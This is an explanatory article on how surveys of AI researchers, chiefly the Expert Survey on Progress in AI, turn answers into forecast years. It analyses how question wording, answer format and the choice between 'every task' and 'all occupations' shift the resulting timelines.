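# Question wording and group differences in surveys of AI researchers' timelines

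## How a survey of AI researchers produces a forecast year

AI timelines are estimates of when machines will reach some stated level of ability, most often the level at which they could do all the work people do. Various teams have surveyed AI researchers for such estimates since 2009. The main series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), led since 2016 by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley.

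The best-known results of the series are calendar years, which depend heavily on the question. For the 2023 edition, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report an even chance by 2047 that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When they asked about every occupation instead of every task, the year was 2116. Respondents who named years for given probabilities also expected a wait half as long as that expected by respondents who named probabilities for given years. A wording gap is a difference like these, between comparable people answering two versions of a question. A group gap is a difference between kinds of respondents, such as researchers educated in Asia and in North America, or academics and people in companies. Both kinds of gap are differences between curves, which are produced in several steps.

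### The respondents

Grace and colleagues collect the names of everyone who has recently published at certain venues and write to each person individually, rather than picking experts by reputation. Most machine-learning research appears at conferences, so in 2016 they invited researchers who had published at the previous year's meetings of two leading ones, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports answers from 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted. The 2022 survey went to a random half of those who had published at the same two conferences, because another survey team had the other half of the addresses. In 2023 the team added two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI), a third machine-learning conference (ICLR) and a journal (JMLR). They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked.

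| Edition | Invited | Respondents | Response rate | Answers on all tasks | Answers on all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 | 21% | 259 | 97 |
| 2022 | Random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | 738 | 17% | 461 | 202 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 | 15% | 1,714 | 774 |

The numbers in the last two columns are much smaller than the number of respondents because each person received only part of the survey. These columns count all responses for 2016, but only those left after data cleaning for the later years. A respondent here is anyone who answered at least one question, a definition given in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In 2023, 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey, compared with 73% in 2022.

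The change of venues seems to have had little effect on comparisons between years. Respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who had not gave 50% dates for all tasks within about three months of each other. Their 50% dates for all occupations differed by about six years, on a forecast about ninety years out.

With a response rate of 15%, the people who answered could differ considerably from those who didn't. The team tried to limit this bias mainly by offering money and by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023 they first tried the survey on two small random groups, one with a $50 reward and one without, and offered the reward to everyone after the first group responded at a much higher rate. They then looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as common among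 respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the base rate, and people in Asia at 84%. The lower participation from Asia matters for the forecast year because respondents who took their first degree there expect human-level machines earlier. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, a post on the survey's methods, infers that a perfectly representative sample would give a somewhat earlier year.

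A check of this kind can only catch bias that shows up in public records. It would miss a tendency to ignore the survey among researchers who think long-range forecasting is silly, because university web pages don't record that opinion. Still, the respondents do not appear to be mostly enthusiasts, since only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. That is reassuring about selection but less so about accuracy, because most respondents had no worked-out view when they opened the survey.

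### The questions

Two questions are about machines that can do everything. The first concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were instructed to ignore any part of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A shop that keeps its human staff out of habit therefore does not delay HLMI, as long as machines could have replaced them. Respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

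Grace and colleagues based this demanding definition on one from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who required only a machine able to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". All else equal, the older definition should produce earlier dates, so a difference between the two surveys' years reflects the change in definition as well as any change in opinion.

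The second question concerns full automation of labor, or FAOL. An occupation counts as fully automatable once machines with no human help could do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". The instructions about jury members and feasibility are the same as in the first question. FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents gave forecasts for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and for an occupation they chose themselves, one they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable.

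Each question comes in two answer formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimate how many years will pass before HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years format, they estimate how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. For FAOL and the individual occupations, the intervals are 10, 20 and 50 years. This difference began as a mistake in an earlier edition of the survey, and the team kept it so that results from different years would stay comparable. The 2016 paper gives the intervals as 10, 25 and 50 years.

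The survey randomly assigns each respondent either the HLMI question or the FAOL question, and separately assigns one of the two formats, with equal odds, for the whole survey. In 2023 the HLMI question drew 875 usable answers in the fixed-probabilities format and 837 in the fixed-years format. Because the split is random, a large difference between those two sets of answers is very unlikely to come from differences between the respondents, so the question format must have caused it. Researchers are not randomly assigned to Asia or North America, or to a university or a company, so gaps between those groups may come from other differences between the people in them.

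### From three answers to one year

Whatever the format, each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, divides the analysis into two steps, fitting a curve to each response and aggregating the curves, and notes that both require judgement.

Some cleaning comes first. In 2023 the team threw out answers in which the probability fell as time went on, which is impossible for an event that either has or has not happened by a given date. They also dropped incomplete answers. Where someone had typed a calendar year such as 2033 in place of a number of years, they converted it. Answers like "never" stayed in, as 100,000,000 years. (In 2022 the team had replaced "never" with the latest year that any other respondent gave.)

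Then comes the fit. For each respondent the team looks for a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, which starts at zero and can have a long tail to the right. Its cumulative form gives the probability that the event has happened by time t:

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)] ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The shape k controls how the curve bends, and the scale θ stretches it along the time axis. The fit uses the k and θ that minimize the sum of squared distances between the curve and the respondent's three points. Two parameters generally cannot match three points exactly, so the curve only approximates the respondent's answers. Every gamma curve also approaches 100% over time, so none can represent the view that there is a one-in-five chance HLMI never happens.

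The next step is to average. At each future date the team takes the mean of all the respondents' probabilities:

F̄(t) = (1/N) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)]

The resulting aggregate forecast is the same as that of someone who picks one respondent at random and adopts that person's beliefs. The published curve pools the two question formats, so the year it gives falls between the years they would give separately. The headline date is when F̄ reaches 50%, and the waiting time is the number of years from the survey until then. In 2023 the waiting time for HLMI was 24 years, which gives 2047.

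An invented example shows how this average behaves. Ana, Ben and Carol answer in the fixed-probabilities format. Ana answers 3, 10 and 23 years, Ben answers 6, 20 and 47, and Carol answers 60, 200 and 470. Gamma curves with shape 2 and scales of 6, 12 and 120 years fit all nine answers to within one percentage point. For shape 2, the formula simplifies to F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ).

| | Chance by year 14 | Chance by year 24 | Chance by year 50 |
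|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 68% | 91% | 100% |
| Ben | 33% | 59% | 92% |
| Carol | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Average of the three | 34% | 51% | 66% |

The average crosses 50% after about 23.5 years. The average of Ana's and Ben's curves alone would cross it after 14, so including Carol's adds almost a decade. Three curves must add up to 150 percentage points for their mean to reach 50%, and Carol's contributes almost nothing in the first few decades, so Ana's and Ben's must supply nearly all of the total.

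If Carol had written "never", the crossing would move only from 23.5 to about 24 years, because her curve was already close to zero over the relevant period. This is why the team could report that their results did not depend on the value they used for "never". But if a fourth respondent, Dave, gave the same answers as Carol's original ones, the crossing would move to about 45 years. If Carol and Dave had both written "never", the average would approach 50% but not reach it in any meaningful time. So while late answers are few, their number matters but exactly how late they are hardly does. As they approach half the sample, how late they are also matters a great deal.

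The three original respondents' 50% answers have a median of 20 years and a mean of 77. The averaged curve's 50% point is much closer to the median. By contrast, its 10% point follows the earliest respondents, falling at about 5 years even though Carol put hers at 60.

The fixed-years format adds another complication for respondents with late expectations, because much of their fitted date comes from the gamma curve and from rounding. If Carol had the same beliefs but were asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years, she would answer roughly 0%, 1% and 4%, and the fitting program would have to use three numbers near zero to estimate a 50% date two centuries away. Even if the shape stays at 2, an answer of 5% for year 40 implies a 50% date about 190 years away, and an answer of 3% implies about 250. This affects FAOL more than HLMI, because FAOL's 2023 waiting time of 93 years is well beyond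 the last date that the format offers.

The published charts also show a 95% band around the aggregate forecast. In the 2016 analysis, the team produced it by resampling the respondents at random 10,000 times and repeating the calculation each time. The band shows how precisely the survey measures the average opinion, not how sure the researchers are. It is narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, though individual forecasts remained as scattered as before. Small processing choices also affect the forecast year. The 2022 HLMI date first appeared as 2059 and became 2060 after changes to the code and the cleaning rules, so a difference of a year or two between editions means little.

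### Framing effects

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a question is put, when its substance stays the same. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read the same outcomes described as deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme and a one-third chance that nobody would die under the second. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

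In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) cite that article as their reason for giving different versions of a question to random subsets of respondents. The two answer formats, for example, both ask for points on the same curve, so a perfectly consistent person would reveal the same beliefs in either. Ana, who wrote 3, 10 and 23 years, should answer the fixed-years version with about 50%, 85% and 99%. In practice, the team saw differences between the formats on every prediction question in 2016. Earlier work on forecasting had also found differences, but gave no clear guidance on which format is more accurate, so the team used both and averaged the results.

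The difference between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is also a framing effect if "every task" and "all occupations" describe the same event. Whether they do is open to argument, so "wording gap" is the safer term.

Not every change of wording has an effect. In 2023 the team asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and showed half the respondents an extra example of such research, about bias in AI models. Both halves gave practically the same answers (p = 0.56, from 1,329 responses). By contrast, Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude lower after reading the odds of some unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". Grace points out that this result has been found only once and would be surprising if it held widely. The examples also gave people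 new information about what small probabilities look like, so the effect is not purely one of framing.

### Surveys since 2023

The 2023 edition of the ESPAI appears to be the latest large survey of AI researchers with published timelines in both answer formats. Grace ran a fourth edition in 2024, but its results were "coming soon" in the FAQ of 31 October 2025, and that FAQ was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog in May 2026.

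A team at University College London ran a larger survey for a different purpose, questioning 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, according to Tech Brew (2025). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) explain in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that they designed it to understand attitudes to a range of issues. Its open question was about what worries researchers most. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team say the value of the answers lies "not in their predictive power" but in what they reveal about how researchers see the risks. Grace has criticised the survey's methods, including its 4% response rate and the exclusion of about 20% of completed responses. Grace is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but the 4% response rate is well below the 15% for Grace's own.

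The date of a survey also matters. Tech Brew cautions that the London team collected its answers before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The ESPAI answers were collected most of a year earlier, in October 2023, so the 2047 date reflects what researchers thought then. Such opinions can change quickly. Between the previous edition, in the summer of 2022, and the autumn 2023 survey, the HLMI date came forward by 13 years.

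In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This finding does not give an arrival date, since a person can want a slowdown whether they expect HLMI in ten years or in a hundred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* provides more recent timelines, comparing experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting contests. Its respondents belong to a panel and are not a sample of conference authors, so their dates do not extend the ESPAI series.

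## All tasks or all occupations

In every edition of the ESPAI, researchers have put full automation of labor (FAOL) many decades after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues give these years for the aggregate forecasts:

| Edition | 10% chance, all tasks | 10% chance, all occupations | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
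| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2025 journal article gives the 2016 survey's date for occupations as 2136 in its text and 2138 in a table. Both dates seem to come from the team's original paper on that survey, where Grace and colleagues wrote 120 years in the abstract and 122 in the body.

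In 2023 the forecast wait was almost four times as long for all occupations as for all tasks. The dates given a 10% probability also differ, by ten to twenty-one years, so the gap appears early in the curves as well.

The FAOL date is also much less stable than the HLMI date. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved by one year and the FAOL date by 28. Over the next year they moved by 13 and 48. This is partly because there were only 202 FAOL answers in 2022, and partly because respondents were split. When Adamczewski plotted the fitted FAOL probabilities for 2080 and 2100, there was one big cluster near zero and another near 100%. The HLMI answers never split like that. With such a split, a modest change in the size of the late group can move the 50% date by decades. Adamczewski's rerun of the team's method puts the 80% date at 2110 for tasks and 2843 for occupations, though the 2843 date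 reflects the tails of the fitted gamma curves more than anyone's opinion.

### The raw answers

Curve-fitting and averaging can exaggerate late answers, so the table below gives the medians of the answers respondents typed. The 2016 figures come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and the 2023 figures from Adamczewski. The top three rows are in the fixed-probabilities format and the bottom three in the fixed-years format.

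| Median answer | All tasks, 2016 | All occupations, 2016 | All tasks, 2023 | All occupations, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 30% | 3% | 50% | 10% |

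(The original paper has 100 years instead of 90 for the 50% chance of FAOL in 2016.)

The gap appears in both formats and in both years, before anyone fits a curve. In the last row, the people asked about occupations had a horizon ten years longer, yet in 2023 their probability was a fifth as high. The two sets of answers overlap less than one might expect, given how widely researchers disagree. In 2023 the median respondent asked about HLMI gave it a 50% chance within 20 years, while only about 15% of those asked about FAOL gave a date that early. About 85% of the HLMI respondents named 50 years or less, while the median FAOL respondent named 70.

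The fixed-years format produces later forecasts for both milestones, but a gap between them remains. The median respondent in that format gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, well short of the 70 years for FAOL in the format that produces earlier forecasts.

### Why occupations should not come later

Grace's team meant the FAOL question as a second way of asking about HLMI, and the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire puts it under the heading "HLMI via jobs". The 2016 survey used three approaches because the team worried about unknown biases in any single one. They asked about HLMI directly, through jobs, and by having respondents estimate how far their own research area had come towards human-level ability, which gives a date by extrapolation.

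In 2023 the extrapolation gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI. That agreement is weaker than it looks, because HLMI can't arrive until the slowest area reaches human level, and a median doesn't show how long that area will take.

The case that FAOL cannot come after HLMI is short:

1. Every occupation consists of tasks.
2. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, then they can do every occupation better and more cheaply.
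3. FAOL therefore arrives no later than HLMI.

Anyone who accepts this should give FAOL at least as much probability as HLMI at every date:

P(FAOL by year t) ≥ P(HLMI by year t)

If everyone's answers satisfy the inequality, so do the averages. Because the survey assigned the questions at random, the two groups' averages should satisfy it too, apart from chance differences. In 2023 the mean probability for 20 years ahead was 34.7% for tasks and 12.3% for occupations.

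The two averages need not be equal. FAOL could easily arrive first, since a machine might be better at a job overall but worse at some part of it. A robot waiter that never mixes up an order could be better at the job than a human waiter, even if it is worse at telling jokes. The wording also suggests an earlier date for FAOL, which requires only that "machines could be built" for each occupation, while the HLMI question is about when HLMI will exist. A careful respondent might reasonably have put FAOL a few years earlier.

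AI Impacts draws the same conclusion on the 2016 survey page, writing that HLMI is "logically required" to come after full automation of labor. The published papers are more careful. In the journal article, the team call the two questions "quite similar" and say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

### Hard cases

Whether an occupation is more than its tasks depends on what counts as a task. A hospital nurse measures blood pressure and gives out medicines, which are plainly tasks. The nurse also notices when a patient who claims to be fine is not, and decides which of six calls to answer first. If a task is anything a worker does, then noticing and deciding are tasks too, and a machine that could do every task could do the job. If a task is a defined assignment with a clear measure of success, they are not, and a machine could master every task and still be a bad nurse.

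Machine-learning researchers habitually use "task" in the narrow sense. In their papers it usually means a problem with a fixed kind of input and a score. But in the survey's definition of FAOL, "machines could be built to carry out the task" for any occupation, so "task" there has the broad sense and refers to the occupation itself.

There is some evidence that respondents saw more in a job than its main product. The 2023 survey asked separately when AI could take a one-sentence research question, run the study and write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference. The aggregate forecast gave this a 50% chance within 19 years, but the forecast for the occupation of AI researcher was later than the 24 years for HLMI. The paper-writing task starts from a question somebody else has chosen, and choosing good questions is a large part of a researcher's job. The two forecasts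 also used different standards. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get a system to do it within a year, whereas for an occupation machines had to do the work better and more cheaply than people, so some of the gap must come from this stricter standard.

If "task" is read broadly enough to cover every duty in a job, machines that can do every task for less than a person would charge can also do every occupation for less. Splitting a job among separate machines could add costs for handovers and idle time. A country doctor may do forty different things in a day, and forty specialised machines would spend most of the day idle. But a fair price for each machine includes its idle time, and coordinating the machines is one more task for a machine to do.

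**Responsibility and trust.** A judge or a ship's captain is held responsible for what happens, and a machine can't be punished. Both questions tell respondents to ignore any aspect in which being human is an advantage in itself, so a literal reader would leave responsibility out of both forecasts. That is harder to do for occupations. Respondents can leave out a single task, but it is not obvious what remains to forecast in a priest's work without its human side. Some respondents may have concluded that machines will never be able to do such jobs.

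If that were the main cause of the gap, respondents would probably have named priests, judges and politicians as the last jobs to be automated. The team sorted the 2023 write-in answers into the categories of O\*NET, a database of occupations. The largest groups were computer and mathematical work (91 answers), life, physical and social science (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). Trust matters a lot in healthcare and management, but those two categories together have 105 answers, compared with 168 for science and computing. Many of the AI researchers apparently thought that the last job to be automated would be similar to their own.

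**Physical jobs.** The term "high-level machine intelligence" may make people think of software, while "occupation" makes them think of a person who can do physical work. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility in their January 2024 preprint, based on their own question testing, in which people may have counted physical work only when thinking about occupations. The journal version omits this suggestion.

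The forecasts for single jobs give little support to the idea that physical work explains the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. In 2016 the median researcher, answering in the fixed-probabilities format, gave a 50% chance of full automation within 10 years for truck drivers, 13.5 for retail salespeople, 30 for surgeons and 50 for AI researchers, who mostly work at a desk. In 2023 respondents expected that in 17 years a machine would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house, some years before they expected HLMI. None of the five largest categories of jobs named as the last to be automated is a manual trade. Physical work may have added something to the FAOL dates, particularly for surgeons, whose automation the 2023 respondents also expected after HLMI, but it seems unlikely to have added fifty years.

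The strongest objection is that respondents may have read "task" narrowly. The effect of this reading would have to be large, because these respondents would need to believe that machines will be able to do every well-defined piece of work half a century before they can do the rest.

### Other differences between the questions

Other features of the questionnaire also differ between the two blocks, and some of them are easy to test against the published numbers.

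**The assumption about science.** Only the HLMI question told people to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. If respondents expected a disaster, that would push FAOL back and leave HLMI alone. But how likely would the disaster have to be? Call its probability q. If the implication argument holds, then

P(FAOL by t) ≥ (1 − q) × P(HLMI by t, given no disruption)

In the fixed-years answers for 2023, the mean probabilities for ten years ahead were 18.3% for tasks and 6.0% for occupations. To reconcile these, q has to be at least 67%, and for twenty years ahead it has to be at least 65%. This treats all respondents as having the same q, which is crude but good enough here. So the researchers would have had to expect a major disruption to science by 2033, with odds of two to one.

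The people who answered the FAOL question clearly didn't think that science would probably collapse within a decade. Just before it, they answered a question about retail salespeople that also included no assumption about science. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave that job a 90% chance of being automatable by 2073. They would hardly have been so confident if they had expected science to collapse. Leaving the assumption out of the FAOL question may account for a few years of the gap between the all-tasks and all-occupations forecasts.

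**Answers of "never".** A respondent might answer "never" for FAOL because they think some job will always need a person. The survey team recorded "never" as 100 million years, so even a few such answers raise the mean a lot. In 2023 the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. About three "never" answers among the roughly 390 in the fixed-probabilities format would produce that figure, and about four would produce the mean for a 90% chance. Among the 875 answers on HLMI, the means imply no "never" answers at 50% and four at 90%.

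Three people in 390 are too few to move a median from 20 years to 70. Respondents could not answer "never" in the fixed-years format, but they could give a probability of zero, and at least 15% of them gave FAOL no chance within 50 years. Some of them may have meant "never" and others "not for a few centuries". Outright disbelief can't fully explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because the gap also exists among the most optimistic respondents. The 15th-percentile answer for when there would be a 50% chance was 7 years for tasks and 20 for occupations.

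**Feasibility and adoption.** The instructions in the FAOL block were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, and the question about the last job included a reminder. Even so, "full automation of labor" sounds like a state of the economy, and the fixed-years version adds to the confusion by asking how likely it is that this "will happen". The January 2024 preprint lists this misreading as another possible cause. A switch to adoption might explain a late answer, since laws and habits change slowly. But the same people gave early dates for drivers and shop staff under the same instructions, so they would have had to start thinking about adoption only at the last question or two.

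An older survey helps a little in judging the effect of the word "occupation". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked about HLMI in terms of jobs. According to AI Impacts, the median dates for something like HLMI in surveys before 2016 fell between 2035 and 2050, so a question about professions can produce early answers. But the 2016 paper's definition covered only most professions, which leaves out the hardest ones to automate, while FAOL includes them.

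People do mix these definitions up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, presents the 69-year gap as an example of a framing effect, but it quotes Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI as though the 2023 respondents had seen it. If they had, the gap would not be puzzling, because there is no reason to expect the same date for AI that can do most professions at a typical human level and AI that can do all occupations better than humans.

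### What naming particular jobs does

The remaining difference, and the largest in the questionnaire text, is what respondents answered first. Those who got the HLMI question read a definition and typed three numbers. Those who got the FAOL question first typed fifteen other numbers, three for each of the four named jobs and three for the last job to be automated. In the 2022 questionnaire, the list of narrow AI tasks, such as folding laundry, came in part five of seven, after respondents had answered about HLMI in part one.

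AI Impacts treated this as the explanation in 2016, under the heading "Asking people about specific jobs massively changes HLMI forecasts". The survey can't establish that, because the definition changed along with the warm-up questions. However, two signs suggest that the hardest job strongly influences the FAOL answer.

The answers to the two questions were similar. In 2016 the median answers were 50, 100 and 200 years for the last job, and 50, 90 and 200 for full automation of labor (FAOL). Many people may have answered about the last job and then given roughly the same answer for FAOL, which is reasonable, since FAOL arrives when the last job is automated.

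The forecasts also moved by different amounts between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues compared the years respondents gave for a 50% chance in the fixed-probabilities format, using averages that leave out the most extreme responses. The forecast for truck drivers barely changed, while the forecasts for retail salespeople and surgeons moved about 3 and 6 years earlier. The forecast for AI researchers moved 22 years earlier, the last job 32, FAOL 38 and HLMI 12. FAOL therefore moved by about as much as the jobs respondents thought were hardest to automate, and by far more than the easy ones.

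Psychologists have studied what happens when a question names particular cases. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to describe it. The theory holds that people judge the probability of a description, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

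P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support. Listing the cases that a description covers ("unpacking" it) tends to raise its support, because people then think of cases that they would otherwise have overlooked. In one of their experiments, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death would have a natural cause at 58% on average. Their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

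To apply this to the survey, let A be "machines can do every occupation by 2043" and B be "there is still some occupation that machines can't do". B is true if even one job is left, such as surgeon, AI researcher or film director. The FAOL block names several such jobs and asks respondents to think of a hard one themselves. That should raise the support for B and lower the probability of FAOL. The HLMI question leaves "some task is still left" vague, and few people will stop to list the tasks. Support theory therefore predicts a gap in the direction that the survey found.

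The size of the gap is harder to explain this way. The mean 2023 probabilities for 20 years ahead, 34.7% and 12.3%, correspond to odds of about 0.53 and 0.14. If the support for "everything is done" is the same in both questions, the support for "something is left" has to be almost four times as large in the FAOL version. In the experiment on causes of death, going from 58% to 73% roughly doubles the odds, and this probably overstates the effect of a single unpacked question because the 73% is a sum of separate estimates. The comparison is rough, but either naming jobs would have to have about twice the effect here that unpacking has in the classic example, or something besides the job list also contributes to the gap.

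Later research by Steven Sloman and colleagues also complicates the theory, because it found that naming unlikely cases can lower a judgement instead of raising it. Truck driving and shop work are unlikely to be the last jobs left, so mentioning them might make full automation seem nearer. If so, any effect that makes it seem further away would have to come mostly from AI researchers, surgeons and the job that respondents had to think of themselves.

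This evidence doesn't show which question better measures what researchers believe. FAOL depends on the last occupation to be automated, so prompting people to think about that occupation could be good practice, and HLMI respondents may have given early dates because the question didn't ask them to think of a hard task. Alternatively, the prompt may focus people on one difficult job and make them too pessimistic about automating it.

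### A question that would separate the explanations

No published survey appears to have separated the effect of the job questions from that of the wording. Every ESPAI respondent who saw the word "occupations" had already answered the questions about specific jobs, and none of those who saw "every task" had. The two groups' questions also differ in their assumption about science. Surveying more people with the same design would only give a more precise estimate of the combined effect.

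The most useful addition would be a version of the FAOL question without the warm-up. It would have the same layout as the HLMI question, including the sentence about science, and would say "occupation" wherever the original says "task". Any gap left between this version and HLMI would come from the words themselves. The rest of the present gap would come from the job questions and the sentence about science. Two further versions would tell those apart:

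| Added version | If the job questions cause the gap | If people read "task" narrowly | If the sentence about science causes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAOL with no job questions first, sentence about science added | Moves close to HLMI | Stays late | Moves close to HLMI |
| FAOL after the job questions, sentence about science added | Stays late | Stays late | Moves close to HLMI |
| HLMI after the job questions | Moves late | Stays early | Stays early |

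The causes could also combine, in which case the dates would land somewhere in between.

This wouldn't need a much larger survey. The 2023 survey had 774 usable FAOL answers, so splitting that group in half would leave about 390 for each version. Comparing the 2022 and 2023 FAOL forecasts revealed a shift of 38 years, with a 95% interval from 13 to 62, even though the 2022 survey had only 202 FAOL answers across both formats. A fifty-year shift from dropping the job questions should be easy to detect.

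Comments already collected in the 2022 survey may provide an easier check. The questionnaire had an optional box after each block where respondents could explain how they had interpreted the questions. People who thought that a task meant something narrow, or that FAOL meant actual layoffs, may well have said so there.

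## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The published years for HLMI and FAOL pool people who gave dates (the fixed-probabilities format) with people who gave probabilities (the fixed-years format), which hides a wide disagreement. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, the forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years among the 875 people who gave dates and after 34 years among the 837 who gave probabilities. The two formats use the same event, definition and instructions. Asking about occupations instead of tasks lengthens the forecast by more than this 17-year gap, but it also changes the description of the event.

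### One curve read in two directions

A consistent respondent has the same curve F in either format, but reads it in opposite directions. For HLMI, the fixed-years format asks for the probabilities F(10), F(20) and F(40). The fixed-probabilities format asks for dates, which mathematicians write with the inverse of F:

t₁₀ = F⁻¹(10%), t₅₀ = F⁻¹(50%), t₉₀ = F⁻¹(90%)

Because F⁻¹ is the inverse of F, F(t₅₀) = 50%. To be consistent, a respondent who answers "20 years" when asked for the date with a 50% chance must also answer 50% when asked for the probability within 20 years.

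Ben, one of the three invented respondents, had a gamma curve with shape 2 and a scale of 12 years. Both sets of questions pick out points on it:

| Years ahead | Ben's probability | Format that asks for this point |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | Fixed probabilities |
| 10 | 20% | Fixed years |
| 20 | 50% | Both |
| 40 | 85% | Fixed years |
| 47 | 90% | Fixed probabilities |

Ben's answers of 6, 20 and 47 years are very close to the 2023 medians in the fixed-probabilities format, which were 5, 20 and 50 years. The other half of the sample should then have given median probabilities of about 20%, 50% and 85%, but they gave 10%, 30% and 50%.

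Medians are safe to compare in this way because, as Adamczewski notes, the median of the dates and the median of the probabilities give the same curve. If half of a group reaches 50% by year 20, then half of the group gives year 20 a probability of at least 50%, so the median probability for that year is 50%. This doesn't hold for averages, since a few answers of "never" are enough to distort the average date.

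### The size of the difference

In the 2023 survey, the fixed-probabilities answers alone would have made 2040 the headline year for HLMI, and the fixed-years answers alone would have made it 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the published forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. That move was still real, because even the 34-year wait from the 2023 fixed-years answers is shorter, as Grace and colleagues point out, than the 37 years that the 2022 survey gave with both formats combined.

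The answers from people who gave dates and people who gave probabilities differ across the whole range of opinion. Among those who gave dates, the most optimistic 15% put a 90% chance on HLMI within 15 years. Among those who gave probabilities, the 85th-percentile answer for 20 years was 75%. At the pessimistic end, the 85th-percentile date for a 50% chance was 50 years away, while the 15th-percentile probability for 40 years was only 10%.

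The medians that AI Impacts published for 2016 also show the gap. Respondents to the fixed-probabilities question, who gave years, had a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. For the fixed-years question, which asked for probabilities, a gamma curve with shape 2 and a scale of 37 years comes within about two percentage points of the three medians and reaches 50% after about 62 years. For 2022, Grace and colleagues report only that the gap was in the same direction. It was probably similar in size to the 2023 gap, since the fixed-probabilities answers moved about 12 years earlier between the two surveys and the combined forecast moved 13 years earlier.

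The two formats also give different results for FAOL. In 2023, the median date given for an even chance of FAOL was 70 years away. The same kind of curve, fitted to the fixed-years medians, reaches 50% after about 157 years, but that requires extrapolating a century beyond the last date in the question.

In nine cases from 2016, a median date in the fixed-probabilities format was the same as a date in the fixed-years questions, so the two formats can be compared without curve-fitting.

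| Milestone and date | Chance, from people who typed dates | Chance, from people who typed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver, 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson, 20 years | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon, 50 years | 90% | 50% |
| Truck driver, 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| HLMI, 40 years | 50% | 30% |
| AI researcher, 50 years | 50% | 10% |
| Surgeon, 10 years | 10% | 5% |
| Last job to be automated, 50 years | 10% | 3.5% |
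| FAOL, 50 years | 10% | 3% |

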